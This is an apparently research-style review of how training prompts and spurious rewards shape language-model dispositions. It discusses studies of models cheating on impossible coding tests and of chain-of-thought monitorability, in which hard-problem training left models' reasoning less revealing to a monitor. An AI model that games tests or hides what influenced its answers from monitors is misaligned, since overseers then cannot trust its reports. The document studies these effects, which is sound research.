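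| Starting model | Answers containing Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Gains from format, incorrect and random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Large from all three |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | From all three, slowest with random |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Clear from format and incorrect |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | | | Clear from format and incorrect |
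| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | None, with some losses |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | | | Little or none |
| Four Llama models | 0% | | | Mostly none, with some losses |

### A habit that grew without informative reward

The Python columns describe a disposition that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short program mid-solution and then writes its predicted output, although it cannot run code. They measured this habit as the share of answers containing the word "python", which rose from 65% to as much as 95.6% with random rewards. A coin-flip reward has zero covariance with any habit, so a forecast based on that covariance would have predicted no change.

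Correct rewards also raised the rate of reasoning in code quickly at first. Without the control run, a researcher might have concluded that mathematics problems teach models to reason in code because code solves them. That explanation of the rise is unnecessary, since random rewards raised the rate too. The rate later fell under correct rewards, as the model's accuracy in plain language improved, but stayed high under random ones, so the reward for correctness probably contributed to the fall.

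Shao and colleagues tested whether the extra code caused the gain in accuracy. They forced answers to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. They also ran training that gave no reward to answers containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped on MATH-500 as much as before. Code reasoning therefore accounts for part of the gain, and other habits, such as repeating text less, may account for some of the rest.

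### How clipping could favor a common habit

Why would a coin flip favor one habit over another? Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from the limit on probability changes that DAPO's Clip-Higher loosens. After sampling a batch of answers, their trainer makes eight updates, each on a different part of the batch. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. With advantage $A$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the quantity to maximize is

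$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Under random rewards, $A$ is independent of the answer and averages zero, so without clipping, the increases and decreases in each token's probability would cancel on average.

Clipping breaks the balance outside the band. Once a token's ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8 the reverse holds. If $\mu$ is the average strength of the positive pushes, the net push on the ratio is

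$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < \rho < 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

This pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities, but it favors likely tokens because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before being pulled down, so it can rise freely and is pulled back only if it falls below 0.68. A token at 0.02 is pulled down as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many batches, likely tokens would tend to become likelier. In a model that already writes code in 65% of its answers, this could make code even more common.

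Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the objective in one, and in the other two they changed batch sizes so that each batch of answers gave only one update, which leaves every ratio at 1. Code reasoning and accuracy rose together with clipping, but neither rose reliably over 650 steps without it. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

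At most, the test shows that clipping makes the gain more dependable. The runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so they may have stayed flat because they trained less. The runs with the term deleted varied widely with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy anyway. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

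Chen and colleagues dispute it in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026). They agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more deterministic under random rewards, but they found that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, they also judged the bias too small to provide a training signal. In their own theoretical model, a strong starting model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so training on random rewards damages it less.

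### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many of the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench newer than either model, both models reproduced the missing text exactly for 0% of the problems. This suggests that guessing accounts for little of the 54.6%, though a good model might guess some endings.

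The pattern also fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. Random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but rewards that didn't use correct labels added at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that no model can have memorized. It combines integers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Since the answers run to many decimal places, a right-or-wrong checker would almost never pay out. They used a graded reward for an output $a$ and a true answer $b$:

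$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Accurate rewards brought steady improvement, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on 5-step problems, which faded at 10 steps. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

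Only accurate rewards helped on uncontaminated problems, but these runs differ from the MATH-500 runs in more than contamination. The training prompts changed from competition problems to bare arithmetic, and the accurate reward changed from right-or-wrong to graded. Random rewards may fail on RandomCalculation because long expressions don't trigger the habits that help on word problems. Wu and colleagues could separate these explanations by training on the original problems with random rewards and testing on newly written problems of the same kind.

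They also found that the untrained model scored much better on MATH-500 without its chat template, the fixed text that developers put around a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that higher score. The untrained model is also a control, and testing it in a poorly chosen format can make any training look effective.

### Where the accounts conflict

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but apply it to stored answers. If pretraining has given the correct answer to a familiar problem a high probability, clipping would make that answer even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5, which is typical in their 10-step arithmetic, would usually stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping would not raise or lower its probability on average. Both teams therefore think random rewards strengthen what is already likely, but they disagree about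 whether that is a way of reasoning or a stored answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) sides with Wu and colleagues, hypothesizing that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieval.

Memorization and the code habit could even be the same thing. Some of the solutions that Qwen2.5 produced from partial problems contained Python, so the model may have memorized solutions written in code, and forcing it to start with Python would then help it recall them. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against pure recall. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem with a different story, which suggests that the habit depends on familiar wording. A habit measured on old benchmark problems may therefore not appear on new ones, so a study of dispositions needs new test prompts even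 when it doesn't measure accuracy.

Neither explanation covers every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards without correct information helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have recalled the answers. They trained versions of OLMo2-7B that its developers had saved partway through building it. A version from the end of general pretraining gained 4.3 points on average from random rewards, while one with just over 0.1% more training, on more specialized data, gained 26.8.

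The eight runs behind that average split into two groups, with four ending between 59.0% and 77.5%, up from a starting score of 13.5%. Gains also varied across later versions. In the twelve that Mao and colleagues took from the specialized stage, average effects ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three exceeded 10. Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards don't help OLMo2 therefore holds for the versions they tested but may not hold for the whole family.

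Mao and colleagues also recorded answers and random rewards once, then trained both versions on the same recordings. The later version gained more from either set (13.7 points against 2.9 on its own answers). Both versions had seen the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so the difference must come from the starting models rather than from the damage that Chen and colleagues describe.

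Their most direct evidence on the effect of prompts comes from replacing each question with random tokens while keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. A prompt can therefore shape what a model learns even when the prompt contains no problem and the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* calls the debate open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

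### Splitting a gain into parts

A researcher might take "correct minus random" as the value of accurate rewards. Gao (2026), in *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?*, objects that this difference includes a gain that needs no checker. A model can improve just by learning to give its own most common answer more consistently. Gao's protocol, posted in June 2026, therefore compares four conditions: no training ($y_{\text{none}}$), random rewards ($y_{\text{random}}$), majority-vote rewards ($y_{\text{majority}}$) and correct rewards ($y_{\text{correct}}$). The total gain then splits into three parts:

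$$y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}} = (y_{\text{random}} - y_{\text{none}}) + (y_{\text{majority}} - y_{\text{random}}) + (y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{majority}}).$$

The equation is true by arithmetic and holds for any outcome, including the rate of a disposition. In Gao's simulations, the middle term depended on how often the model's most common answer was right. When that answer was right on 80% of problems, the checker contributed only 5% of the difference between correct and random rewards. When it was right on 20%, majority voting reinforced mistakes, and the checker had to offset that effect.

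However, the simulations have a serious gap because they don't reproduce the large effect of random rewards. Random rewards changed simulated accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas Shao and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B attribute 21.4 points to random rewards, 5.7 to majority voting and 2.0 to the checker. Gao's "re-audit" of models like Qwen-Math, which attributes 98% of the difference to majority voting, is also a simulation. The real training runs used only two small models and 50 test problems. Gao's claim that the majority-voting effect changes sign between the models is based on +4 points for one and −2 for the other, which amount to two problems and one problem. Gao also describes the Llama model as having the weaker prior, but it had the higher starting score. The four conditions are worth adopting, but the percentages are not reliable enough to apply to other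 models.

### A rule for crediting prompts

In a hypothetical experiment, a team trains models on hard or easy problems, with correct or random rewards, and measures how often each model checks its work.

| Training prompts | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 45% |
| Easy | 30% | 28% |

Checking is 20 points higher after training on hard problems than on easy ones when rewards are correct, and 17 points higher when rewards are random and the model's success on a problem no longer affects what it learns. Those 17 points might come from the hard problems' length or wording. The remaining 3 points, $(50-45)-(30-28)$, could be there because checking solved hard problems and so spread.

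A disposition can therefore be credited to a prompt property only if it exceeds what the same prompts produce with an uninformative reward, in more than one family of starting models. Testing several families matters because one family can have an unusual habit, as Qwen2.5-Math does with code, or may have memorized the test. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both safeguards for research on training methods. This rule is necessary but not sufficient, since showing that difficulty mattered still requires a run with easy prompts. It also doesn't suit properties that work through the text of the prompt, such as Mao and colleagues' instruction, because they can change a disposition even when the reward is random. The right comparison for those properties is between two random-reward runs with different prompts.

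Shuffling the correct rewards among the answers within each group would also control for difficulty better than flipping a fair coin. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of getting mixed rewards, and so being informative, under correct rewards. Under a coin flip, almost every group gets mixed rewards, so the control would practice far more on hard problems than the run it is supposed to match. With shuffling, each prompt would keep the dose of training it gets under correct rewards, but the rewards would no longer indicate which answers were right. Both runs also need the same number of attempts at test time. A single random run isn't enough, as the split among Mao and colleagues' eight runs shows.

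A decline in code reasoning comes close to passing. In Shao and colleagues' runs, correct rewards reduced code use in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, but random rewards did not. Both models are less accurate when they use code. *Mirage or Method?* reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. The decline exceeds its control in two model families and, for Qwen, in two subjects. But neither team varied a property of the prompts while holding the rest of the training recipe fixed, so it is unclear whether easier, harder or differently worded problems would have reduced code use as much.

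## Experiments that change only the training prompts

An experimenter can test whether harder or differently worded problems change a habit by training the same starting model twice, replacing one set of training prompts with another in the second run. The algorithm, reward rule and amount of training stay the same. Both trained models then answer the same test prompts, and the difference in their behavior estimates the effect of changing the training prompts.

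These experiments always estimate the effect of replacing some prompts with others. If a tenth of the training set changes from algebra to geometry, the model gets more geometry and less algebra, and either could change its habits. The estimate also depends on what "the same amount of training" means. Hard problems tend to draw longer answers, so two runs of 400 steps can need very different amounts of compute. They can also differ in their number of informative groups (those with both right and wrong answers), because a problem that the model rarely solves produces fewer of them than one that it solves half the time. To match that number, the experimenter would have to draw more hard prompts and use more compute to generate the extra answers. Matching steps, compute or informative groups can each be reasonable, but the experimenter estimates a different effect in each case.

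### Easier and harder problems

Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six subjects, for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). To study the effect of problem difficulty, they trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either all of their mathematics problems or a filtered set of mostly harder ones.

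| Test | All mathematics problems | Mostly harder problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder questions about tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

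Training on harder problems raised scores in mathematics but lowered them on HumanEval, the easier programming test. Cheng and colleagues' tests during training had at most 200 problems each, so a 3-point change is six problems or fewer. The drop on HumanEval amounts to about 15 of its 164 problems and is harder to attribute to chance. Cheng and colleagues also saw accuracy on HumanEval collapse after about 100 steps. The table gives each run's best score, so the model may have scored below 73.1 by the end of training.

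The model may have lost the ability to program, or it may have picked up a habit that got in the way. For example, if it had begun to treat every request as a mathematics problem, it would fail programming tests even if it could still program. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but reading the failed answers might.

The filter removed easy problems, but it also reduced errors in the reference answers and cut the set from 118,200 problems to 54,400. Cheng and colleagues had a weaker and a stronger model attempt each problem 16 times, and removed problems that the weaker model solved at least 15 times. They also removed problems that the stronger model never solved or that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one, because both patterns often point to a wrong reference answer. At 512 prompts per step, 200 steps use 102,400 prompts, which is less than one pass through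 the full set but almost two through the filtered one. A third run on 54,400 problems picked at random from the full set would show how much the repetition mattered.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) directly measured the disposition of monitorability, which is how well a model's written reasoning lets a reader see what influenced its answer. They gave models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had endorsed option B. Another language model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.

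The score for a question starts with how often the hint works. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that match the hint when it is present and $p_0$ the share that match it when it is absent. Some answers would have matched anyway, so only a fraction $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the matches are due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the matching answers, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1},\,1\right)\times\sqrt{c_0\,c_1},$$

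where $c_0$ is the share of answers without a hint that the monitor correctly clears, and $c_1$ is the same share for answers that had the hint but did not follow it. For example, suppose that three of four answers match the hint when it is there and one of four when it is not. Two thirds of the matches are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags one of the three matching answers and makes no false accusations, the score is $(1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5$.

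Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 400 steps on easy, medium or hard mathematics problems.

| Training problems | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Science tests | General tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In all four subjects, monitorability was lowest after training on hard problems, which is some of the best evidence that difficulty affects a disposition. But mathematics accounts for more than half of the gap between the medium and hard averages. The score also excludes every question on which the hint had no effect, so the three models may have been scored on different questions. The results also come from only one small starting model.

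Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model rarely solved the hard problems, so training had little to reinforce and the model never developed consistent ways of reasoning. This doesn't fit well with their definition of a hard problem as one the model answers correctly 1 to 8 times out of 16. With 16 answers per prompt, a problem with a pass rate of just 1/16 would produce an informative group 64% of the time, and at 1/8 this rises to 88%. The explanation could still be right if the model's pass rates were lower during training. They selected the hard problems using statistics that came with another team's dataset, and their own runs cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, which may have turned some correct solutions into failures. Recording the share of informative groups in each run would settle this.

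### Training on a single problem

If training on a set of hard problems changes a model's behavior, the effect might come from all of them or from a few. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the extreme form of substitution, training on one problem at a time. To measure difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted each problem eight times. Problems it solved every time counted as easy, those it never solved as hard, and the rest as medium. The experiment used ten problems from each level, with one training run per problem. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 64.0.

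| Level | Share of correct answers at the start of training | Lowest and highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70–0.88 | 65.0–68.6 | 66.3 |
| Medium | 0.59–0.81 | 64.6–72.0 | 67.3 |
| Hard | 0.00–0.43 | 48.0–71.4 | 63.5 |

Easy and medium problems were barely different treatments, because their starting pass rates overlapped. Eight attempts are too few to separate a pass rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7. The hard problem with the best result had a starting pass rate of 0.43 and was probably a medium problem mislabeled as hard by chance. A problem with that pass rate fails eight times in a row only about 1% of the time, but the training set has 7,500 problems, so this could easily happen to some of them.

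The model never earned any reward on three of the hard problems, and the runs on those problems ended with scores between 62.8 and 64.0. These runs are accidental controls, since the model had no correct answers to learn from. Their scores stayed close to the starting score, so the fall to 48.0 in another run is unlikely to be test noise.

Training on one hard problem, a geometry question with the answer 40, was enough to clearly change the model's disposition. The model happened to earn reward for writing only the boxed number, without any reasoning. Over 58 steps its average answer shrank from about 511 tokens to 46, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, which suggests that the habit of skipping the reasoning had spread to other problems. With another training seed, the first rewarded answer might have included a full solution, and the same prompt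 might then have encouraged reasoning instead. Measuring the problem's average effect would require repeating the run with different seeds.

The paper also looks for changes inside models trained on whole sets of easy, medium or hard problems. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. The experimenters trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features on a model that had seen all the problems, then applied it unchanged to the other models. They called a feature unique to one level if its link with reasoning words grew strongly during training at that level but not at the other two.

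By this count, hard problems produced 35 unique features, easy ones 5 and medium ones 4. But an appendix interprets only about five of the hard features and calls the rest probable statistical artifacts. The paper is also inconsistent about what hard problems strengthened. The appendix links the five features to words such as "implies", "assume" and "maximize" and describes them as evidence of advanced proof-style reasoning. Elsewhere, the paper reports that training on hard problems mostly strengthened features for filler such as "is" and for the letters that name points in geometry. Medium problems strengthened features for solution steps such as "substituting" and "simplifying", and easy ones strengthened features for direct calculation.

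A second run on the same problems would show how many "unique" features appear by chance. Without it, the count of 35 is weak evidence that hard problems change a model's reasoning in a special way. A feature may also become more active because the model now writes more text that activates it, in which case it reflects the new habit without explaining it.

Answer length is one such habit. The paper reports shorter answers after training on easy problems and longer ones after training on hard problems. Part of the reason is probably that GRPO's averaging gives each token of a short answer more weight than each token of a long one. On easy problems, most answers are right, and the short ones are reinforced most per token. On hard problems, most answers are wrong, and the long ones are penalized least per token. If this is the cause, keeping easy problems in the training set should shorten answers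 less under a method such as DAPO, which weights all tokens equally. An experiment could test this by keeping the same prompts and changing only the averaging.

### Subjects and their order

Cheng and colleagues also compared subjects by training a separate model on 3,000 problems from each. During training, answers grew longer in mathematics and science, grew shorter in code, logic and questions about tables, and stayed about the same length in simulation, where the model predicts what a program will do. This counts against the common belief that reinforcement learning always makes answers longer.

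Cheng and colleagues tracked the length of each model's answers to problems from its own training subject, so differences in length may not reflect different dispositions. A model trained on tables may write short answers because questions about tables need only short answers. To show a disposition, all six models would have to answer the same new problems. The experiment comes closer to this in its comparison of two runs that included the same logic problems. Answers to these problems shortened from the start in the logic-only run, but first grew longer and then shorter in a joint run on all six subjects. This difference must come from the other subjects, the larger dataset or chance.

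Xiong and colleagues trained two starting models for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction following (obeying constraints that a program can check), and gave all the resulting models the same tests. Over the first 300 steps, monitorability rose by an average of 0.17 for instruction following, 0.11 for mathematics and for code, and 0.06 for science. They measured these gains at each run's best checkpoint in that period, so a score that only fluctuated would also have shown a gain. The ranking is therefore more informative than the sizes of the gains.

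A better comparison is between two of the mixtures that were each trained on for 800 steps, one with all four subjects and one without instruction following. Peak monitorability was higher with instruction following in both starting models, by 0.09 in Qwen3-4B (0.63 against 0.54) and by 0.08 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (0.50 against 0.42). The agreement between the two models makes a fluke less likely. But each subject has its own checker, so removing instruction following changed how the model earned reward as well as what the prompts were about.

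It's also unclear what the higher score means. More monitorable models paid more attention to the prompt, which is where the test puts its hints. A model that has learned to attend to every phrase of a prompt might mention the professor's opinion without becoming more open about other influences. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make a model seem more monitorable than it is. They therefore ran a second test that changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes to match. The two measures agreed well for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model.

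The order of subjects may matter too. Xiong and colleagues trained both models for 600 steps on the mixture without instruction following, then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. The smaller model's peak monitorability was 0.566, compared with 0.500 when all the subjects were mixed together. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was negligible (0.639 compared with 0.633). The smaller model's gain may have nothing to do with order, because the sequential run lasted 1,200 steps and the mixed run only 800. The sequential run also included almost three times as much instruction following, which made up about 27% of the mixed run, or the equivalent of 215 steps. To isolate order, an experimenter would train on the same two blocks in reverse order, with the same number of steps in each.

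### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

The largest experiment of this kind changed only a small part of the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a language model to generate conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. Each conversation came with its own grading criteria. In one example, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier, and a good answer withdraws the claim. The experiment goes beyond reasoning RL, because no program can check such an answer against a known solution, but the design is the same.

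They trained one model on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data and another on the same mixture with 5% of the data replaced by the new conversations. Both models had the same starting point and amount of compute. They then compared the models on 53 independently constructed evaluations of deception, cheating on coding tests, safety, health advice and related behavior. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

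A health-only version of the experiment tests whether the effect carries over to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in a blog post that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data had done especially well on alignment evaluations. That comparison was between models trained with different recipes, so the better scores could have had many causes. They therefore trained a model in which the replaced 5% consisted entirely of health conversations with rewards for beneficial behavior. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, significantly so on 14. Its score for not cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly was 0.400, up from 0.136. Its score on an evaluation of general misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily have been chance ($p = 0.27$).

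Another version removed all health and science conversations from the replaced 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations. These two runs make it unlikely that the improvements came simply from training on the subjects tested.

Jagadeesh and colleagues describe one model for each version, and their error bars reflect variation between test samples. A significant result therefore shows that two particular models differ, but part of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs. Using many evaluations doesn't solve this, because a lucky run could improve many scores at once. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's models, they found that scores on different evaluations were somewhat correlated.

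The model trained on the new conversations also did better at programming, which is odd and a reason for caution. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, against 23.4% for the baseline. Training a model to be careful and honest may make it a better programmer, or the two runs may have differed for reasons unrelated to the conversations. Repeated runs would show which. Three versions of the new data all produced gains, which is reassuring, but an unlucky baseline run would make all three look good.

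Refusals explain some of the change in behavior but probably not most of it. The new model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at requests that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This comparison leaves out the requests that the new model was most likely to refuse, so it may somewhat overstate or understate the overall effect.

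### Separating the prompts from the reward

The swap replaced standard prompts with new conversations but also added a reward for beneficial traits. The unanswerable-problem experiment of Shi and colleagues had the same weakness, since only the mixed runs rewarded "I don't know". Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained another model on the same new conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven.

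This gives three of the four cells in a two-by-two design, which combines each set of prompts with each kind of reward.

| | Ordinary reward | Trait reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | Baseline | Not reported |
| New conversations | No significant improvement on 10 evaluations | Significant improvement on 7 of 10 |

The bottom row shows that the reward mattered when the prompts were the new conversations. The left column shows that the conversations had little effect on their own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards shape dispositions than that prompts do.

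It doesn't follow that the prompts were unimportant. Write $y_{ij}$ for a disposition score with prompts $i$ and reward $j$, where 0 means standard or ordinary and 1 means new. The quantity

$$(y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00})$$

tells us how much more the trait reward achieves with the new conversations than with standard prompts. The missing cell is $y_{01}$. If a trait reward on standard prompts brought the same improvement, the new conversations would have been unnecessary. If it brought none, the improvement would need both the reward and the right prompts.

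Prompts are likely to matter here because a reward for honesty can change a model only if some of its answers are more honest than others. An ordinary algebra problem may give the model few chances to be dishonest, so nearly every answer would earn the same trait score. The new conversations put the model under pressure, which makes its answers vary more in honesty. They could therefore strengthen the effect of one reward while having no effect under another.

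To fill the missing cell, the experimenter would have to write new trait criteria for standard prompts, because the existing criteria belong to particular conversations. For a coding task, a criterion could be that the model reports honestly which tests failed. The ordinary rewards in the left column would also need to match. A grader for general helpfulness may score answers differently from the graders for OpenAI's standard data, so even the comparison in that column may mix a change of prompts with a change of reward.

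The health-only result also needs a control. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the helpfulness reward on conversations from all domains. A run using that reward on health conversations alone would show whether health prompts contribute to the improvement in coding behavior.

### Separating difficulty from what comes with it

Even when the reward rule stays the same, a swap can change several properties of the prompts at once. Hard problems lead to longer answers and fewer informative groups. They also include more wrong reference answers, because a problem appears hard when a model's correct answers to it are marked wrong. In an example from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the question asks for the total cost of taking pills for 14 days. The model correctly answered $574 but earned no reward, because the reference answer was $41, the cost for one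 day. A model trained on enough problems like this might learn to guess which answer the checker will accept, and a researcher would attribute the habit to difficulty.

An experimenter can remove many of these differences by matching the two sets before training.

| What may come with hard prompts | How to make the sets equal |
|---|---|
| Fewer informative groups | Draw prompts until each update has the same number |
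| Longer answers | Choose easy and hard prompts that draw equally long answers from the starting model |
| Wrong reference answers | Check the answers in both sets in the same way |
| A smaller set, with more repetition | Draw the same number of distinct prompts for each set |

The length limit on answers can change a disposition even when the prompts stay the same. Xiong and colleagues trained three models on the same mathematics problems with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens per answer, and average monitorability was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29, respectively. Hard problems could therefore have reduced monitorability partly because they led to longer answers. Length may not explain the whole reduction, since changing from medium to hard problems lowered the average by 0.15 and doubling the limit lowered it by 0.07. But the 0.07 can't simply be subtracted from the 0.15, because the limit is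 not the actual length of the answers.

An invented example shows what matching could reveal. Suppose a model checks its work in 30% of test answers after training on easy problems and in 41% after training on hard ones. The easy problems mostly had short solutions, and the hard ones mostly had long ones. The experimenter then builds four new training sets of equal size and trains a model on each.

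| Training prompts | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28% | 40% |
| Hard | 30% | 42% |

Greater difficulty raises checking by 2 points at either length, and longer solutions raise it by 12 points at either difficulty, so most of the original 11-point gap came from length. This comparison requires problems that are easy but long, such as a sum with many simple steps. If the dataset has too few of them, the experimenter can write more.

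Adjusting for answer length after training, unlike matching on it beforehand, can remove part of a real effect. For example, training on hard problems might lead a model to check its work because it leads the model to write longer answers. Comparing only answers of equal length from the trained models would then hide some of that effect. Adjusting afterwards makes sense when length distorts the measurement, as it can in counts of the word "wait". A researcher could then report the count both per answer and per thousand words. If the difference appears only per answer, the models may differ in how much they write but not in how often they reconsider.

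Rewriting problems is another way to separate properties that tend to occur together, because it can change one property and leave most of the others alone. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* rewrites hard problems so that the model works backwards from the answer. One original problem gives an equation, $x^2 - mx + 2 = 0$, and asks for a quantity $q$ that depends on its roots. The rewritten version replaces the 2 with an unknown $z$, states that $q$ is 9/2, and asks for $z$. The subject, the wording and most of the numbers stay the same, but the model is more likely to solve the problem in at least some of its attempts.

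After training on the rewritten problems, the average score on five mathematics tests was 36.9. The paper compares this with a row for the original hard problems that averages 30.9, but every figure in that row is identical to the untrained model's. A fuller table in the paper gives 31.9 for training on the hard problems, which puts the benefit of rewriting at about 5 points. Part of that benefit could come from having more problems to train on, since a problem with several numbers yields several rewritten versions. The rewritten problems also require working backwards instead of forwards, so they differ from the originals in more than difficulty.

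A study of dispositions could adapt the method by rewriting each problem once, so that both sets are the same size, and measuring how often the trained models check their work on new problems. It could also include rewritten versions that are no easier than the originals. If those changed how often the models checked their work as much as the easier ones did, the cause would be the backward form of the question rather than its difficulty.

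## How much runs differ by chance, and how to vary several factors at once

OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment had only one model per version, so it could not show how much of its result was due to chance. An experimenter needs to know how large a difference chance alone produces before attributing a difference to the prompts.

### Four sources of variation

Suppose a model checks its work in 41% of test answers after training on hard problems. Chance could have affected that figure in four ways.

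| Source | What could have been different | What reduces its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt draw | Which hard problems from the pool entered the training set | New draws, each with its own runs |
| Training seed | The order of the prompts and the answers sampled in training | More runs |
| Test sampling | The answers the model happened to write on the test | More test answers |
| Judge | Which of those answers counted as checking | Comparison with human labels |

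More runs and more test answers don't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge for detecting abstention was right 88% of the time. If a judge misses the check in 12% of answers that contain one and reports a check in 12% of answers that don't, true rates of 30% and 40% appear as 34.8% and 42.4%, which shrinks the difference from 10 points to 7.6.

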